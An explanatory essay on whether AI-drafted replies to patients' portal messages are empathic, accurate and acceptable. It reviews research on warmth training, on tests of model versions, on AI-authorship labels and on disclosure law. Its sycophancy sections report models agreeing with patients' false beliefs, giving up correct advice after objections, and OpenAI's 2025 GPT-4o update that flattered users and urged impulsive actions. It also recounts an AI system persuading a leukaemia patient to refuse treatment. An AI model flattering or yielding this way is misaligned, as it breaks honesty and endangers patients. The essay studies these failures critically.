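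A company's newer model can also be better than its older one in some ways and worse in others. The table shows some of the scores Ye and colleagues report for two OpenAI models.

| Score out of 5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability of replies for the user | 2.79 | 3.80 |
| Progress on the user's problem | 2.98 | 3.64 |
| Empathy | 3.70 | 3.66 |
| Safety | 4.60 | 4.33 |
| Average of all ten measures | 3.50 | 3.77 |

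The difference in empathy is too small to matter. But a hospital that looked only at the average would see an improvement and miss the lower score for safety.

Companies' reports are of limited use for tracking such changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* compares the new model with the previous version of ChatGPT, but warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not directly comparable, because the company's policies, test data and grading methods change over time. A hospital that compared two years of these reports could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

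It could instead keep a fixed set of patients' messages, with names removed, and run them through every new version before anyone uses it. The set should include long conversations, badly typed messages and angry ones. Patients would then rate the old and new replies side by side. This has to happen before the old version is withdrawn, as companies do with old models and as Laban and colleagues note about their own experiments.

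### Notes that look tired

The best-known challenge to the idea that AI doesn't tire is *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (2023). Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan analysed notes from 129,228 visits to one American emergency department between 2010 and 2012. They trained software to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the past seven days from notes by doctors on their first shift in a week. The software used each note's length, readability and kinds of words, and how predictable each word was from the words before it.

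Predictability was the most useful clue to fatigue. Doctors with a heavy workload wrote more predictable notes. They also used "I" and words such as "think" and "believe" less often, and words expressing certainty more often. But the detector was far from precise. Given one note from each group, it would score the busier doctor's note as showing more fatigue about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

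Hsu and colleagues argue that the detector nevertheless picks up real fatigue. Its scores were higher for notes written overnight, and they rose with the number of patients a doctor had already seen on that shift. This suggests that doctors' writing changes over a day's work, which is some of the evidence the case for AI otherwise lacks. But the notes were records of care, not messages to patients, and nobody rated their warmth.

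The final version of the study, *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician fatigue* (2025), also links the scores to doctors' decisions. For each standard deviation increase in predicted fatigue, tests for heart attack were 19% less likely to find one, which suggests that doctors were choosing the wrong patients to test. In the 2023 version, the detector's score predicted this drop, but the number of days a doctor had worked did not. Hsu and colleagues think the score captures tiredness better than a work schedule can. Although the researchers adjusted for the patient's main complaint, the link could also arise because low-risk patients with routine symptoms lead to both predictable notes and negative tests.

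They then applied the detector to notes written by a language model and found that predicted fatigue was 74% higher than in physicians' notes. The University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?* attributes this result to "popular AI language models". According to the 2023 version, which has the same figure, the notes came from GPT-2, a small model released in 2019. The researchers had trained it further on the hospital's notes and could not use a larger model because the records had to stay on the hospital's computers.

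GPT-2 rewrote the history of the patient's illness in 1,471 notes. When it chose words with some randomness, its versions scored 8% above the average for predicted fatigue, while the physicians' originals scored 66% below it, a difference of 74 percentage points. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable word, its versions scored 189% above the average. The abstract of the 2023 version gives the increase as 17%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

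The comparison is also partly circular. The same GPT-2 model measured how predictable each note was, and a model tends to assign high predictability to its own text. The 74% is therefore poor evidence about the systems that hospitals use now. But *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* supports the broader point. It compared notes by physicians and language models on identical psychiatric cases, and the models' notes had more sentences, a less varied vocabulary and more repeated phrases.

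The detector responds mainly to predictable wording, which tired doctors and language models produce for different reasons, so its results don't show that a model gets tired. Even among doctors, it seems to respond to more than fatigue. In the 2023 version, notes about Black patients scored higher than notes about white patients, by more than twice the difference between night and day shifts. For Hispanic patients, the gap was nearly four times that difference. Doctors had not worked more days before seeing these patients, so they may have written about them more generically for other reasons. A model trained on such notes could learn to write about these patients more generically too.

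Hsu and colleagues suggest why predictable notes might be worse. If software can guess what a doctor will write about one patient from notes about others, the doctor may not be paying much attention to that patient. The same reasoning applies to empathy. A model can write "I understand how worrying this must be" without using anything the patient wrote, because the sentence fits almost any message to a clinic, while one about the patient's sister who had breast cancer would fit very few. Judged by predictability, a model might write much like a tired doctor at the end of a shift, even early in the day.

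Some predictability is useful, since instructions for taking a tablet should be the same for everyone. But a hospital that wants consistent warmth faces a conflict, because lowering the temperature makes a model's individual replies more alike and, the GPT-2 experiment suggests, also more formulaic. The hospital could check for this by swapping the sympathetic sentences in replies to two different patients and asking raters whether they notice. If they don't, those sentences show little understanding of either patient.

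### Scattered lapses and repeated faults

Tired doctors and faulty models also distribute their poor replies differently. Suppose 40 physicians each answer 25 messages a day and write curtly in the last five, so that 200 of their 1,000 replies are curt. A patient who writes five times a year, at random times, has about a 67% chance of getting at least one curt reply, but only about a 0.03% chance of getting five.

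Now suppose the hospital switches to a model that replies well to everyone except the 5% of patients who write in halting English. Only 50 replies out of 1,000 are poor, so the hospital's average improves a great deal. Yet those patients get a poor reply every time they write, so asking the same model again does not help them.

The example exaggerates both cases, since some physicians are always curt and a model's faults rarely follow such a clear pattern. But the evidence on typing errors, race and gender suggests that some of a model's failures follow a pattern, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the breakdowns they found were systematic. A repeated fault is easier to correct than tiredness in 40 people, because one change to the prompt or the model can fix it for every patient. The hospital has to find the fault first, though, and it probably wouldn't show up in average satisfaction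 scores.

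## Does a warm model stay accurate and candid?

Some faults in a model's replies could raise a hospital's satisfaction scores. A patient who hopes nothing is wrong may prefer a message that agrees with her to one that tells her to come in, and may rate it as kinder. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes its replies less accurate. If making a model warmer also makes it more sycophantic, there is reason to doubt the fifth premise of the argument for AI, that patients lose nothing of equal worth.

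### Why training can reward agreement

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by having people or software score its replies, then adjusting its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Many of these scores reflect people's preferences, including a preference for agreement. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that replies matching a user's stated view often earn higher ratings, so training on ratings can make a model less truthful. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five commercial assistants they tested and thought training was the likely cause.

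Frightened patients add to the problem because they want reassurance and often can't judge whether it is justified. If the woman with the mammogram writes that it's surely nothing and that she would rather wait until spring, a reply that calls her plan sensible will please her.

Another possible cause is that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect their relationships, so a model trained on their writing may learn evasion along with warm phrasing.

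### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer makes it less accurate and more sycophantic. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies more warmly. The instructions, printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend, but leave every fact unchanged and add little length.

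The team trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. It then compared each model with its original version on questions with known answers.

| Type of question | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite a common falsehood | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

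Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the worst-affected models and conditions. Even 7.4 points is a large increase for models that originally got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 when the user suggested a wrong answer and expressed emotion. Clinics often hear from patients who are upset and have already settled on an explanation, the conditions in which the warm models did worst. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the team works, gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models respond that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call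 coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points. They did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not simply made them worse in general.

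The most important check used the same conversations but rewrote the replies in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Three of the larger models trained on these replies did about as well as before or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the loss of accuracy, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

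When the researchers asked three models for warmth in a system prompt instead of retraining them, the losses were smaller and less consistent. But Qwen-32b still lost up to 14 points when users stated a false belief.

### Warmth or retraining?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) suspected that retraining a model on casual chat makes it worse at exam questions, whatever the tone. They assembled 15,870 such conversations and trained three small models on three versions of them. One version kept the original replies, another made every reply warm, and the third matched the tone to the subject. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged across the three models.

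| Type of question | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Questions that invite a common falsehood | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| General knowledge | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |

Training on the original replies damaged the models as much as training on warm ones. This seems to contradict the result for cold replies, but the two teams used different models. Ibrahim and colleagues tested cold replies only on larger models, while all three of Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion weights or fewer, and small models may be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations. Their result weakens the case against warmth for small models, but it doesn't explain why larger models got worse with warm replies and not with cold ones.

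In a second experiment by Shi and colleagues, warm models kept their medical knowledge but became less honest about what they knew, a less favourable result than the paper's title suggests. The researchers trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone matched to the task. Warm training changed scores on medical exam questions by no more than 2 points, but it lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. With matched tones, two models lost 6 and 8 points on that test and the third gained 20.

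Prompting for warmth had unpredictable effects. The warmth instructions from the Oxford experiment cut GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge score from 73% to 62%, while a prompt that reserved warmth for emotional content avoided the loss. The Oxford instructions also cut Llama's medical reasoning score from 43% to 22% but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%.

Emotional messages can also cause errors in models that haven't been made warmer. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes pointed the user to crisis support without answering the question.

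### When the patient is wrong

A model can be sycophantic without having a warm manner. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave each of five models 50 requests, such as to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. In earlier tests, the models had matched such brand and generic names almost perfectly, but three GPT models still went along with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B did best but refused only 21.

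GPT-4 and GPT-4o did much better when the prompt told them that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. With both additions, the models refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. But a hospital can't write a reminder for every fact a patient might get wrong.

Training on 300 illogical requests worked more broadly, raising GPT-4o-mini's refusals of such requests about a separate set of cancer drugs from 12% to 100%. Chen and colleagues say this did not make the models refuse too much, but the two retrained models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests. Patients are unlikely to find a reply empathic if it refuses a sensible question.

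In a newer study, *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases. A simulated patient then insisted on the same mistaken diagnosis for three messages without adding any new symptoms.

When patients believed a wrong diagnosis, the models adopted that belief in 23% of the cases that could be scored. This rose to 43% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed. Some models also accepted invented diseases. Gemma-3-27B did so in half of the conversations about them, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

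Mild doubt from the patient, without a suggested diagnosis, led the models to change their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. The patient had offered no new evidence, and accuracy fell, although it can be sensible to reconsider when a patient objects. When the patient suggested a wrong diagnosis that was close to the right one, even Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on exam-style cases. GPT-5.6 Luna also dropped about a fifth of its most confident diagnoses after patients merely asked it to clarify something, which looks more like the inconsistency that Laban and colleagues measured than like sycophancy.

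The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the cases used more clinical language than most patients would, so the rates may differ in practice. But Manoranjan and colleagues open with a real case from 2025. Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, refused the treatment his oncologist recommended because an AI system had convinced him that he had a rare complication. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the system cited, and both contradicted the system. Riley agreed to treatment too late and died of the cancer.

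A model that starts with safe advice can also abandon it when a patient persists. In an example from *MedPRESS* (2026), a model gave safe answers for three messages about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen. It then agreed with the patient, who had cited outside material and demanded agreement.

### A new manner for every user at once

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

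The update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, the update did well in most of OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and released it because of the users' response. OpenAI has since said that it will add such tests and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

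OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model misled people, and the update affected a consumer product, not a hospital's messaging system. Still, a hospital that chose between two versions of a model by patient satisfaction alone could make the same mistake. The more agreeable version would score higher, and every patient would get it on the same day.

### A cough and a blood pressure tablet

Suppose a man has been taking ramipril for high blood pressure for a month. He writes that it has given him a dry, tickly cough, that he feels fine otherwise, and that he is going to stop taking it.

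A validating reply might read, "I'm so sorry. A cough like that is exhausting. You know your own body best, and it makes complete sense to stop a tablet that's making you feel worse."

A cold but correct message might read: "Cough is a known side effect of ramipril. Do not stop taking it without medical advice. Untreated high blood pressure increases the risk of stroke."

A reply can also be both kind and candid: "A cough that won't go away is wearing, especially when you felt well before you started the tablets. Ramipril may well be the cause. Please don't stop taking it on your own, though. Most people can't feel high blood pressure, so yours could be high even when you feel fine, and over time that can lead to a stroke. Other tablets are much less likely to cause a cough, and your doctor can talk to you about switching. Is the cough keeping you awake? If your face, lips or tongue swell,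 or you have trouble breathing, call the emergency number straight away."

The last reply sympathises with the man's complaint but disagrees with his plan. He is entitled to stop the tablets, but he should know the risk and the alternative. The kind phrases do not make the advice less accurate.

Someone who scored these replies only for empathy might rate the validating one as highly as the kind and candid one. A hospital therefore needs patients to judge whether a reply is kind and a clinician to check whether it includes the facts the patient would rather not hear. The hospital should also test what happens when the man writes back, "I really don't want to keep taking it." Manoranjan and colleagues' results suggest that an objection with no new information might change the advice.

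### Is the trade-off built in?

Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every method of making a model warm reduces its accuracy. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) also gives some reason to think the problem is avoidable. It tested 13 fairly small models and found that an agreeable persona made some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, much more sycophantic, but had little effect on others or even made them less sycophantic.

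The remedies are still incomplete. Shi and colleagues trained models to be firm with users who were wrong, professional about medicine and warm with people in distress. In the best case, the models resisted agreeing with the user in only 9.6% of answers, up from 3.7%. The researchers also assigned tones by type of question, but many patients' messages fit several types. The man with the cough, for example, needs medical advice, sympathy and disagreement in the same reply.

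Commercial models have become less sycophantic, but possibly also less warm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much less sycophancy than in the previous version, but slightly more replies that were discouraging, dismissive or moralising. People who tried the model before release also had the informal impression that it was cooler and more reserved in personal conversations. Another Anthropic model did the scoring, but Manoranjan and colleagues independently tested nine models and also found Sonnet 5 the least sycophantic.

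Supporters of AI can also reply that clinicians are not always candid. Doctors presumably soften bad news as other people do, and a tired doctor may find it easier to agree with a patient than to argue. But models may agree more often than doctors do. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study covered users' actions in general, so it is only a rough guide to medical advice.

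None of the medical experiments put physicians under the same pressure. Researchers could send physicians the same mistaken beliefs and objections through a simulated patient portal, then count how often the physicians changed correct advice. If they did so as often as the models, sycophancy would be a much weaker reason to prefer a physician's reply.

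## What changes when patients know the words come from AI?

Patients may value even a warm, accurate reply less if they know a model wrote it. Researchers have studied this with three kinds of experiment that people often confuse. In blind tests, raters judge replies without knowing who wrote them, and AI usually does well. In labelling experiments, researchers tell raters who wrote a reply, truthfully or not, and measure how that changes the rating. In choice experiments, people choose who will answer them before they see any reply. The woman with the mammogram might, without contradicting herself, like the model's reply best in a blind test, rate it a little lower once she sees the label, and still ask for a nurse next time.

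### Identical words, different labels

Perry, the psychologist who argues that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy, led the largest set of labelling experiments, nine studies with 6,282 participants reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025). AI wrote the replies to participants' own emotional experiences, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. These participants found the replies more empathic and supportive. They also felt more comforted and understood, and less distressed or annoyed, according to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*.

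In the first study, people who were told that a human wrote the replies rated them 0.34 standard deviations higher than people who were told that AI did. If ratings follow bell curves, the average person in the human-label group gave a higher rating than about 63% of the AI-label group. The effect was modest, and people rated the replies as empathetic under both labels.

The label affected some kinds of empathy more than others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which researchers had the model emphasise understanding, shared feeling or concern. Participants rated replies that showed understanding almost the same under either label, but they rated replies that expressed shared feeling or concern higher when they thought a human had written them. A chatbot that identifies itself might therefore lose little by telling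 the woman that the word "incomplete" frightens many people, but more by telling her that it shares her fear.

Rubin and colleagues also found that participants rated a reply labeled as human-written lower when they suspected AI had helped write it. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the labels, because the researchers did not control who became suspicious. A reply that seemed formulaic could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

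*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the first study as a course project, using a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among 272 participants, the penalty was 0.47 standard deviations, with a roughly calculated 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.71. The penalty therefore persisted with the newer model but was not clearly larger than before. It was again clearer for shared feeling and concern than for understanding.

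Both teams studied brief exchanges about everyday emotional experiences. Their participants were not patients waiting to hear from a clinic.

### Medical advice under true and false labels

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested how the named author affects ratings of replies to 65 of the Reddit questions that Ayers and colleagues had used. Each of 1,454 American adults, recruited online, read one question and one reply and imagined being the patient. The researchers varied both who wrote the reply and who participants were told wrote it. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

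| Real author | Author named to participants | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

In this experiment, labeling ChatGPT's replies as a chatbot's lowered their ratings by 0.35 points for empathy and 0.36 for trust. ChatGPT's replies still scored higher than the physicians' on both measures when both were labeled truthfully, so the wording affected the ratings more than the label did.

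That may not be true in a clinic. The replies came from volunteers writing to strangers, and Ruben and colleagues warn that physicians may write differently to their own patients. Averaged over the four conditions, ChatGPT's wording raised empathy ratings by about 1.0 point and the physician label raised them by about 0.3. In the studies that Howcroft and colleagues pooled, AI's typical lead on messages from private records was about a third of its lead on public forums. If ChatGPT's 1.0-point lead also shrank to a third, honest labels would cancel nearly all of what remained.

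The sample was also uneven, with 978 people who thought they were reading a physician's reply and only 476 who thought they were reading a chatbot's. Participants had to name the stated author correctly to stay in the study, so the imbalance may have arisen because more people overlooked or disbelieved the chatbot label.

An earlier pair of experiments tested a case closer to a draft reply. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same advice about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited. The stated author was a physician, an AI system, or a physician working with AI, depending on the group.

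In the first experiment, participants rated advice labelled as coming from AI as less empathic (a standardised difference of 0.27) and less reliable (0.28) than advice labelled as coming from a physician. Advice attributed to a physician and AI together did no better than advice attributed to AI alone, with differences of 0.26 and 0.29 from the physician label. In the second experiment, participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved at all. None of the labels changed how easy participants found the advice to understand.

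These results are discouraging for hospitals that expect a clinician's review to remove the penalty. But Reis and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted the combination of human and AI more after being assured that humans would make the final decision. The label "AI and a doctor" doesn't specify which of them decided what to say. Neither experiment recruited people as patients, and participants judged answers to someone else's question, though the second sample was representative of the British population by age, gender and ethnicity.

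### What patients said

The best evidence from patients is a survey at Duke University Health System, reported in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). The survey went to a patient advisory committee in late 2023, and about 96% of the committee's members were past or current patients. It contained three invented portal exchanges about a prescription refill, a medicine's side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the others, which physicians checked and barely changed. Some replies came with a statement that a human or AI had written them, and others came with none.

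The 1,455 people who answered preferred the AI's text to the physicians' text. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. Naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming a human. This effect did not clearly differ between the two kinds of text, so if both were honestly labeled, an AI reply would still satisfy these patients slightly more than a physician's, by roughly 0.17 points (0.30 minus 0.13).

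Overall, 78% of respondents were satisfied when they believed AI had written the message, compared with 82% when they believed a human had. Cavalier and colleagues expected disclosure to matter more for serious topics but found no clear sign of this, though the sample may have been too small to detect it. The respondents were older and better educated than those who did not reply. They were also reading about hypothetical problems, and someone whose own scan might show cancer could care much more about who was answering.

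The penalty may extend from the message to the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or described with no mention of AI. Any mention of AI made the physician seem less competent, trustworthy and empathic. Even administrative use lowered willingness to book an appointment from 3.61 to 3.32. A practice that advertises its use of AI for paperwork, as Howick would allow, may therefore lose some goodwill even if it doesn't use AI to write to patients.

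A label is only one influence on whether people accept advice. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) reports that people found advice more credible when they thought it came from a licensed nurse than from AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more, especially when the risk was high. Advice to keep taking the tablet may seem wrong to the man with the ramipril cough whoever gives it, and an AI label could make it slightly harder to accept.

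### Which source people choose

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht tested whether people would choose a human or AI to respond to them, which ratings of a reply do not show. Their four studies had 691 participants, some recruited online and the others university students. In the first three, people imagined themselves in situations such as finding that their father had died. They then picked from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth, participants described six experiences of their own and chose whether a human or AI should respond to each.

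| Study | Participants | Choices of a human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined suffering | 152 | 57.1% |
| 2. Imagined suffering, students | 196 | 57.8% |
| 3. Imagined good and bad events, students | 195 | 62.1% |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 148 | 58.4% |

People chose humans about 59% of the time overall, yet in every study they rated the AI replies higher after reading them. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". In the fourth study, 48% of participants mostly chose humans, 26% mostly chose AI, and the rest chose each equally often.

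AI's lead in the ratings depended on who wrote the human replies. In the second study, where student assistants wrote them, AI led by 0.83 points for empathy. In the third, where they came from trained crisis responders and other people whose writing the researchers had selected for its quality, AI led by only 0.18 points. This fits the blind medical comparisons, where AI did best against brief replies by strangers.

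People also rated only replies from sources they had chosen, which may have raised AI's ratings. In the fourth study, only 119 of the 140 people who returned to read their replies had one from each source. Those who had refused AI for all six experiences had no AI replies to rate. Hospitals should therefore be wary of assuming that patients who avoid a chatbot would like it if they tried it.

The studies complicate Perry's argument that effort gives empathy its value. People felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort, and in two studies this link was stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort by the length and detail of the text.

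Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that some people would wait up to two years for a human to respond, or even just to read what they had written. In one experiment, according to Nautilus, 40% accepted a wait that long, so the other 60% preferred the chatbot's immediate reply.

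The length of the wait did not affect how many people chose a human. This suggests that many were expressing a principle, since a reply in two years would be little help with a current problem. Those who waited said they wanted someone who could understand them and care. A woman who fears she has cancer can't treat the choice so abstractly. She might prefer a nurse to a chatbot if both could answer tonight, but would choose the chatbot if the nurse couldn't answer until Thursday.

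Wenger similarly suggests in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. Participants in the experiments on choice could always choose a human, so the results provide little evidence about that situation.

### Will people get used to it?

Many of these studies were done when few patients had knowingly received a message from AI. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that authorship may matter less as such messages become common. Wenger and colleagues cite evidence that good experiences with AI can reduce people's aversion to it.

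The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). In two experiments, online participants rated relationship advice written by people or by GPT-4, with the source labelled correctly or incorrectly. In the first experiment, which had 641 participants, the label made no significant difference to any rating. Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to friendly text from AI.

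A simpler explanation is that many participants hardly noticed the label. The researchers excluded 31% of the original sample for failing to recall their instructions. When they repeated the label on every page in the second experiment, with 500 participants, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and ratings of how far the author seemed to share the reader's emotions from 3.41 to 3.08. Ratings of understanding and motivation to help also differed by label, but not enough to pass the researchers' strict test of significance. Festor and colleagues conclude that they found little bias against AI, which fits their first experiment better than their second.

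Outside medicine, *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (2025) found no significant difference in trust between messages whose writers disclosed using AI and messages whose writers disclosed working alone. Readers may accept AI's help more easily when a person remains the author, although Reis and colleagues found no such tolerance for medical advice.

Other evidence counts against the idea that familiarity removes the penalty. Zhao still found it in late 2025. In the Penn State interview, Cameron says that people who used AI more often were not more willing to choose its empathy. Frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, so this doesn't show whether one patient would become more willing over several years. But it suggests that using AI for work or searches is not enough to make someone want comfort from it.

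Familiarity with AI could also close the gap between ratings of human and AI messages by lowering the human ones. Perry warns in ScienceBlog's *People Prefer Human Empathy Over AI, Even When Identical* that people may begin to assume every message is AI-generated and so doubt the sincerity of them all. Patients might then give a surgeon no credit for spending ten minutes on a careful reply.

To find out whether people are getting used to AI, researchers would need to repeat the same experiment with the same patients over several years, using labels the patients can't miss. The researchers should report whether ratings of AI messages rise or ratings of human messages fall.

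### Whether to tell patients

A hospital may lose part of the benefit it hoped to gain from AI if it tells patients about it, but it may lose their trust if it doesn't and they find out. The loss from disclosure is easier to estimate. Disclosure lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points among the Duke patients and lowered empathy ratings for ChatGPT's replies by about 0.35 points in Ruben and colleagues' experiment.

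Researchers know much less about the harm done when patients discover that AI wrote the messages they received. *Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions a patient who was disappointed to learn that she had been talking to a chatbot rather than a human provider. It also describes a study outside health care in which people who suspected their partner of using AI-generated replies found that partner less cooperative. Neither shows how patients would feel about their own doctor after discovering months of undisclosed AI use. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a November 2026 commentary on a review of AI in patient communication, points out that no study in the review measured trust directly.

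Comparing satisfaction scores alone could favour concealing AI's role while missing a wider loss of trust. Suppose disclosure lowers every patient's satisfaction by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, while concealment lowers it only for patients who find out. If one in ten found out, their satisfaction would have to fall by more than 1.3 points each for concealment to reduce average satisfaction more than disclosure. Those patients might also start to doubt everything the clinic sent, including messages its physicians had written themselves, and tell other patients why.

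In the Duke survey, satisfaction was about the same with no statement as with a statement that a human had written the message. Cavalier and colleagues infer that patients may assume a human wrote to them unless told otherwise. They argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that clinicians, who already have more power in the relationship, should not add to it by hiding the source. Ruben and colleagues likewise call disclosure an ethical imperative, and the supporters of empathic AI whom Inzlicht represents also reject concealment. The case for disclosure therefore doesn't depend on higher satisfaction scores.

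How to disclose AI use is less settled. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, argues that a bare notice may mean little to patients, while a technical explanation may overwhelm them. Hospitals could let each patient decide how much to hear, but this would be hard to manage.

The disclosure statement that the most Duke patients (33%) chose first, out of five, named Dr. T. as the author and said that automated tools had helped. This wording is reassuring, but it doesn't mention AI, and it would mislead patients if Dr. T. had only clicked "send". A more exact statement would say that AI drafted the message and that Dr. T. read and changed it, and would tell patients how to reach her with questions.

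### What the law requires

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each communication must include a disclaimer that AI generated it, along with clear instructions for contacting a human. In a letter or email, the disclaimer goes at the beginning, and in an online chat it must stay visible throughout. The law does not cover administrative matters such as appointments and bills.

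California's disclosure requirement exempts any AI-generated communication that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed. A clinic must tell a patient when a chatbot answers her directly, but not when her physician reads the same text and sends it unchanged. Yet participants in Reis and colleagues' experiments rated AI-assisted advice lower even when they believed a physician had also worked on it.

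Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use an AI system in relation to a health care service or treatment. They must do so by the date they first provide the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. This requirement may cover AI-drafted replies, but patients could not tell from a single notice at the first visit which later messages AI had helped write.

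The White House's 2022 AI Bill of Rights, which Cavalier and colleagues discuss, went further in principle. It said people should know when an automated system contributes to an outcome that affects them, even if it is not the only contributor. But it was guidance, not law. In California, what patients learn about AI-drafted replies therefore depends on their clinic's policy. When a clinician's review replaces the disclaimer, the protection it gives patients depends on how carefully the clinician reads the draft.

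## What happens when clinics use AI to communicate with patients?

California's exemption assumes that a clinician has the time and attention to check what a model has written. Several hospitals have used AI-drafted replies long enough for researchers to see what clinicians do with them. There is less evidence about AI that edits a clinician's own words, questions patients directly, or takes notes so the clinician can listen. Researchers have also measured effects on staff more often than on patients.

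### Draft replies

When a patient sends a message through the portal, the records system passes it and part of the patient's record to a language model. The clinician then sees a draft reply and can start from it or write a new one.

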